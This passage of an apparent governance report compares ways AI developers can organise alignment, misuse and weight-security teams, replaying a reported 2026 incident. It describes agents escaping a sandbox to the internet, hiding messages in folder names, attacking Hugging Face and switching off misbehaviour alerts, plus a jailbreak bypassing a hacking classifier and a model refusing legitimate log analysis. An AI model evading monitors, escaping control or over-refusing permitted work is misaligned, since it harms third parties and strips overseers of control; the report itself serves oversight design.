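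The auditors have to be separate from both the safety teams and product staff. A safety researcher who moves into audit could end up judging controls they designed, so the paper recommends a cooling-off period. It favours employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for some audits. This can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, but outside reviewers may then see less of the evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, for example, relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions, with little direct inspection of the evidence behind them.

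Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while major frontier models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three could come out between audits. Gomez and colleagues also suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks after a warning. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the announcement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even a quick review would have finished too late to prevent that attack, though it could have exposed the weakness in escalation. Their paper compares options but doesn't test them at a developer.

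### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the White House accord all call for developers to manage severe risks from their models. None requires a developer to merge its safety and security teams, hold shared reviews or appoint a liaison between the two teams.

| | Legal force | Who must be responsible | Independence from builders |
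|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding law | People at board, executive and operational level, and providers of assurance | Recommended route includes an overseeing executive with no research or product role |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Left to the developer's own governance practices | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Left largely to the developer | Not required |
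| White House accord | Voluntary | An internal team, under a board committee | Outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee |

**The EU Code.** The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. It helps their developers meet four duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as evaluating models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against cyber and physical attack. A developer that signs the Code commits to a single "Safety and Security Framework", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The framework covers both safety and security, though separate teams can write its parts.

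Commitment 8 of the Code resembles the three-lines model. It requires the company to allocate responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company can meet this requirement by following a suggested arrangement, in which executives such as the head of research own the risks and a different executive supports and monitors the work. The monitoring executive must not also be responsible for research or product development.

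OpenAI has signed the Code. It could not follow the suggested arrangement if Glaese or Chen were the monitoring executive, since both are responsible for research. It could give that task to somebody else, or argue that another arrangement is adequate.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the risks of using models inside the company, and the internal governance for carrying it out. The law doesn't prescribe an organisation chart, but it does require an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, and the company must tell its officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. A safety researcher's warning can therefore reach them even if a manager is unwilling to pass it on. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires a similar published framework.

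Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House AI accord on 29 September 2026. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and ensure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent board committee will receive reports from all of them. The accord's four points don't specify which executive the internal team answers to, and they don't mention protecting model weights from theft.

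Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories can choose their own auditors and methods. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's monitors would notice. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

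Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the terms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It has described the first assessments as focusing on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. By that description, they won't test how well the security teams protect the weights from outsiders.

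## Which arrangement suits a developer whose alignment, misuse and weight-security teams report separately?

A developer whose alignment, misuse and weight-security teams report separately should probably keep them separate, hold shared reviews for planned decisions, and have a joint incident lead on call for emergencies. Small developers may do better to merge two or all three teams. Nobody has compared these arrangements in a test at an AI developer, so the choice has to be made by reasoning, including about how well car makers' practices would carry over to AI developers.

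### How far the car pattern carries over

Car makers that follow ISO 26262 rate hazards on a shared scale, and the rating determines how independent the checks must be. OpenAI wrote its own scale in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches a High capability threshold can't go to customers until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that reaches a Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI also monitors more capable models more strictly. It requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August it extended the requirement to every use of the stronger Astra model with tools.

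This resembles the integrity levels, but OpenAI both writes the thresholds and rates its own models. Its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, whereas ISO 26262 requires someone from outside the department to check every hazard analysis. The ratings are also based on less data. Engineers know roughly how often cars brake on motorways, but nobody knows how often a new model will try to leave its sandbox, and that rate can change during a training run.

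A car project has a clear start and end, and its checks follow its stages. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would never have reached a release check, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. OpenAI has since begun checking much smaller units of work. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Before the model produces more output, a central service called Control Room must confirm that the job may continue. If the service fails, all such jobs stop. Checking each job suits AI better than one check before release, although a safety case helps only if someone with the right knowledge reads it.

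A car maker also can't sell a new type of vehicle in the European Union until a public authority approves it. The four organisations that OpenAI engaged as assessors in November work by agreement with the company. The published terms give them access and some freedom to publish, but no power to block a release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for one of them, Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

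Courts usually act only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Car regulators examine how a manufacturer organises its cybersecurity work, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance at AI developers covers organisational controls.

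The biggest difference from cars is that an AI agent can itself act against security controls, for example by looking for passwords. A car's safety engineer can assume that a faulty component won't deliberately disable the alarm, and its security engineer can assume that the attacker is a person. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts from a system that monitors models for misbehaviour. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). An engineer who finds an alert switched off can't tell at first whether the cause is a software fault, a dishonest employee or an agent. OpenAI similarly called the Hugging Face intrusion a failure of alignment as much as of security.

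AI developers can still copy the car industry's named responsibilities, its grades of independence, and the rule that neither team changes a system without giving the other a chance to object. But they need more than occasional meetings between two managers. The managers in the brake example meet at four stages of a long project, while those at an AI developer may have to make a joint decision at short notice, outside working hours.

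### The arrangements on six criteria

The ratings below are judgements. They assume that the developer has about 60 specialists across the three teams and uses only the arrangement being rated.

| | Merged team | Shared reviews | Joint incident lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a warning crosses teams | Strong inside the team, weak for warnings from outside it | Weak between reviews | Strong, if staff know whom to call |
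| Speed of response | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Depth of expertise | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Visibility of trade-offs | Weak | Strong | Fair |
| Control of secret information | Weak | Strong | Fair |
| Cost of changing over | High | Low at first, then a steady cost in time | Moderate |

The main reason to combine shared reviews with a joint incident lead is that their weaknesses are nearly opposite. Reviews put disagreements in front of an executive and let each team control its own files, but they are slow. An incident lead is quicker, but decides alone and needs access to every team's alerts.

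The criteria don't matter equally. For a developer whose models are poor at hacking, a slow response may do little harm, and depth of expertise could matter more. Speed can matter more when models are good at hacking. At OpenAI on 19 July 2026, agents were reading stored secrets less than three hours after the alert.

During a reorganisation, there is a period when staff don't know who makes decisions. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research functions. On the same day, OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nothing suggests that the reorganisation affected the response, but an incident can happen during any reorganisation. Shared reviews avoid most of this disruption, since a developer needs only a list of triggers, a coordinator and a person to decide. An incident lead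 takes more work to set up, because the developer has to train at least five people for the rota.

### Replaying OpenAI's chronology

Any claim about what would have happened at OpenAI under each arrangement is speculation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the three earlier decision points rest on OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on that account too.

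| | Merged team | Shared reviews | Joint incident lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late May:** who would have known? | The whole team, if one of its members saw the behaviour | Nobody until the next review, unless the trigger list included unauthorised internet access | The lead on duty, if the observers called |
| **Late May:** who could have stopped the run? | The team's manager | The decider, once told | The lead |
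| **27 June:** who would have known? | Whoever was on call, and the manager | The on-call staff | The lead |
| **27 June:** who could have stopped the test? | The manager or on-call staff | On-call staff, if the test had broken a condition of its approval | The lead |
| **5 July:** who would have known? | The team, if it had kept a record of old alerts and read it | All three teams, before the restart | The lead, if the previous lead had left a record |
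| **5 July:** who could have prevented the restart? | The manager | The decider | The lead, until a senior executive overruled the decision |

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the same server. Somebody at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour around that time. Pausing the training run then would have been the best decision, since agents based on the model it produced later led the attack on Hugging Face.

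A merged team would have helped only if the observers belonged to it, and OpenAI doesn't identify them. With a joint incident lead, observers on any team could have called the same person, who could have paused the run that day. But they would first have had to realise that a note between agents was worth reporting. Shared reviews on fixed dates would probably have been the least useful of the three arrangements.

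On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and let the test continue. A mixed on-call rota might have put an alignment researcher on duty that Saturday, and a joint incident lead would have had clear authority to stop the test. Either could still have made the same mistake, because people expect strange traffic during a hacking test.

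A shared review held before the test might have been more reliable. Its conditions would probably have included that each agent works alone and has no internet access, since OpenAI already expected both. The message board broke the first condition. If breaking a condition ends the approval, on-call staff can stop the test without first judging how serious the behaviour is. This works only for conditions that the reviewers thought to include.

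By 5 July the server had failed, and the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. If a restart had required a shared review, the three teams would have met on 6 July with their dismissed alerts, including the one from 27 June, and the evaluators could have brought their list of unsolved tasks.

The joint incident lead has a weakness if the role rotates weekly. With a rota that changes on Mondays, the lead on duty on 27 June would have finished two days later, and a colleague would have dealt with the failed server. The company would again have depended on somebody reading a written record.

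Even a good review might not have prevented the attack. After the restart, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and passed messages in folder names, a method nobody had seen before. A reviewer couldn't have predicted either. A cautious decision-maker might still have kept the research model out of the tests or insisted on live monitoring.

A merged team could have helped at every point, but another arrangement looks at least as good each time. An incident lead looks better for late May, and a shared review looks better for 27 June and 5 July.

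### A suspected theft of weights

Suppose that at 02:10, a monitoring tool detects an employee's account copying an unreleased model's weights to an unfamiliar machine. The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and 500 have been copied in 25 minutes. At that speed, the rest will take 75 minutes. An incomplete copy is little use to a thief, so stopping the transfer matters more than identifying the person behind it.

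When an employee's account starts transferring model weights, the employee might be stealing them or making an authorised backup. An outsider might have stolen the employee's password, or an agent might be using the account. The security engineer on call can block the transfer in any of these cases. An alignment researcher is needed only if the logs point to an agent.

When an insider is suspected of copying weights, a joint incident lead from the security team suits this developer best. The lead stops the transfer, preserves the logs and tells only the people who must act. A large merged team could be just as quick, but if everyone can read its alerts, the suspect may see them too. A shared review can't meet in time to respond, but it can decide beforehand how fast anyone may copy weights and how many people must approve a copy. OpenAI already limits how fast staff can use unreleased models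 through software interfaces, and it requires several people to approve access to the weights.

A lead who investigates colleagues needs someone else to take over when the suspect is a close colleague or the lead themselves. Insider threats are a practical concern. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or attempting to use a device to record private conversations. ETV Bharat reports that he allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and concerns recorded speech, not model weights.

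### A jailbreak that spreads among users

In the second invented case, a user publishes a prompt that gets past the classifier for hacking requests. By noon, 100 accounts have used it, and the number doubles every two hours, so it would reach 6,400 by midnight.

The misuse team can do most of the urgent work alone, by blocking the prompt and its variants and suspending the worst accounts. The alignment team needs to find out why the model's refusal training failed, which may take weeks. Less obviously, the security team also has work to do, because someone could hide the same prompt on a web page, and one of the company's own agents with access to internal systems might read it.

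A filter that is too broad also does harm. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 to analyse the attack on its systems, the model refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* also reports that Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days in June under American export controls, and that Anthropic brought it back with a filter against a single technique for finding software flaws. This suggests that a narrow filter can sometimes replace withdrawal, although a government caused the outage, so it isn't a model for a developer's own response.

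A team that combines alignment and misuse staff would do best here, because the people who understand the classifier and those who understand the model's training would start work together. A joint incident lead would mainly make sure that somebody warns security. Shared reviews would again help before the event. They could require a contingency plan before launch, and *Deployment corrections* (2023) explores such plans for models that prove dangerous after release.

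The ranking therefore changes from case to case. Merging all three teams never ranks first, although merging two does in the jailbreak case. The invented cases cover only problems that somebody has already detected, and other cases could favour a different arrangement.

### Combining reviews with an incident lead

Several published proposals favour closer links between teams, mostly through shared frameworks and decisions rather than a single manager. Lin and colleagues regard AI safety and AI security as distinct disciplines that need a single framework for managing risk, supported by teams from several professions. According to *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), speakers at the 2026 SAE World Congress, a meeting of vehicle engineers, wanted engineering, product, operations, safety, legal and policy staff to govern AI systems together, and thought shared decision frameworks would reveal problems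 earlier. Chang and colleagues also favour a single framework, though they work for Cisco, which sells security products. The Red Hat researchers come closest to describing an organisation chart, with separate structures inside one risk function.

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. OpenAI's governance framework has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company decided to add a procedure for misaligned models to the AI safety plan. An escaped agent could still fall under both plans, so a developer with two plans should also decide which one takes precedence.

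In the combined design, each team keeps its own manager and specialists. The teams review dangerous work together before it starts, and their approval ends automatically if someone breaks a condition. A joint incident lead, drawn from the three teams by rota, is always on duty and can stop work but not restart it.

| Decision | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who can halt work |
|---|---|---|---|
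| Start a large training run | An executive without training or sales targets | The three team leads and the head of research | The joint incident lead, or any team's on-call specialist |
| Test a model with its safeguards off | The same executive, or a deputy for repeated tests | The three team leads and the evaluators | The joint incident lead, or any team's on-call specialist |
| Respond to a severe alert | The joint incident lead | On-call specialists from all three teams; in a suspected theft, only those the lead chooses | The joint incident lead, any on-call specialist, or the monitoring software if nobody answers |
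| Restart after an incident | The executive, at a shared review | The three team leads and every incident lead who handled a related alert | The joint incident lead, if someone breaks a condition of the restart |
| Restrict a released model | The misuse lead for filters and account bans; the executive for withdrawing the model | The alignment and weight-security leads | The joint incident lead, for up to 24 hours |

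In an emergency, the lead can stop work first and consult afterwards. The executive has no training or sales targets because the person who approves a run shouldn't gain from its finishing on time. All incident leads write in one alert record, which shows all three teams the general pattern of each event but restricts sensitive details to named people. Without that record, the change of leads after 27 June would have broken the chain again.

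OpenAI already has several of these parts, including the joint alert rule and Control Room. It has not publicly described a person who would lead both functions in an emergency, or an executive who would have to hear from all three teams before a restart.

### The case against the combined design

The combined design may be an expensive answer to a problem that software could solve. If monitors read the agents' reasoning and Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds, the company may gain little by training five incident leads. Monitoring is also expensive, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers, but it runs around the clock. A developer that can afford only one of the two should probably start with monitoring.

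Somebody still has to write the conditions that a monitor enforces and decide when work may resume. Somebody also has to notice when a monitor stops sending alerts, because OpenAI's agents have shown that they can switch them off.

Extra meetings are a smaller drawback, at least for a large developer. Two full reviews a week, each taking five people half a day, would use 40 hours, or one full-time job. That is less than 2 per cent of the working time of 60 specialists. Preparation would take more time, and the total would rise quickly if managers started sending every awkward decision to a review to avoid responsibility.

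Giving more people the power to stop work leads to more false alarms. Suppose three people can each halt a 30-day training run, and each wrongly does so on one day in 50. The chance of at least one needless halt is 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent if only one person has the power. Most such halts should last only hours if the executive or a deputy is always reachable. Otherwise, staff will learn that stopping a run makes them unpopular, and may hesitate when the danger is real.

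Unclear responsibility is harder to fix. After an accident, the executive can say that the incident lead could have stopped the run, the lead can say that the run met every condition the teams had set, and the teams can say that the executive approved it. In a merged team, one manager is clearly responsible. The decision table reduces the problem by naming one decider for each decision, but each of the others may still assume that somebody else has checked. Srinivasan and colleagues blamed this diffusion of responsibility for many of the lapses in their AI teams.

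A developer can test for this with drills. It could plant a harmless copy of a message board in a test and see whether anyone reports it, how long the report takes to reach the lead, and whether the lead stops the test. If people repeatedly disagree about whose job it was, the developer should simplify the design.

### When to merge two of the teams

Alignment and misuse are usually the best teams to merge. Their tools and transcripts already overlap, and when an agent does something harmful, both teams have to work out whether a user prompted it. In December 2023, OpenAI had one team to prevent misuse of its existing models and another to prepare for superhuman ones. By 2026, its head of safety systems appears to have overseen much of both kinds of work. Merging the two teams makes particular sense for a developer that publishes its weights. It can't run classifiers on other people's computers,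 so the model's training is its main protection against misuse.

Merging the misuse and weight-security teams could make sense if the main threat is organised attackers. Both teams investigate hostile people who hide their identity, and a group that abuses customer accounts may also be trying to steal the weights. The merged team would need separate rules for customer conversations, which security staff don't normally need to read.

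The alignment and weight-security teams are the hardest pair to merge because they disagree most about who should see what. A developer could merge just the work that overlaps most. For example, it might put four alignment researchers and four security engineers under one manager who runs the sandboxes for hacking tests, and leave everyone else where they are.

The best arrangement depends most on how many specialists the developer has. With a dozen, a five-person incident rota would take nearly half the staff, and two reviews a week would use about 8 per cent of everyone's time. A developer this small should probably merge all three functions and pay an outside reviewer. At 30 or so, it might merge alignment with misuse prevention and appoint one person to link the merged team with security. The combined design starts to look practical at around 60, although these numbers are rough and depend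 on how much dangerous work the company does.

More capable models make both speed and secrecy more important. An agent that can hack leaves less time to respond, which is a reason to have a joint incident lead with authority to act at once. The same model is a more attractive target for thieves, which is a reason not to open security files to a large merged team. A developer could use OpenAI's thresholds to decide when to add joint work. Below High, it could review only releases and unusual tests. At High, it could add reviews before every test without safeguards and have an incident lead on duty while such tests run. At Critical, the danger exists during training too, so it would need reviews before and during the run and a lead on duty at all hours. It should have this round-the-clock rota working before a model reaches Critical, because the first incident may come during the training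 that takes the model over the threshold.
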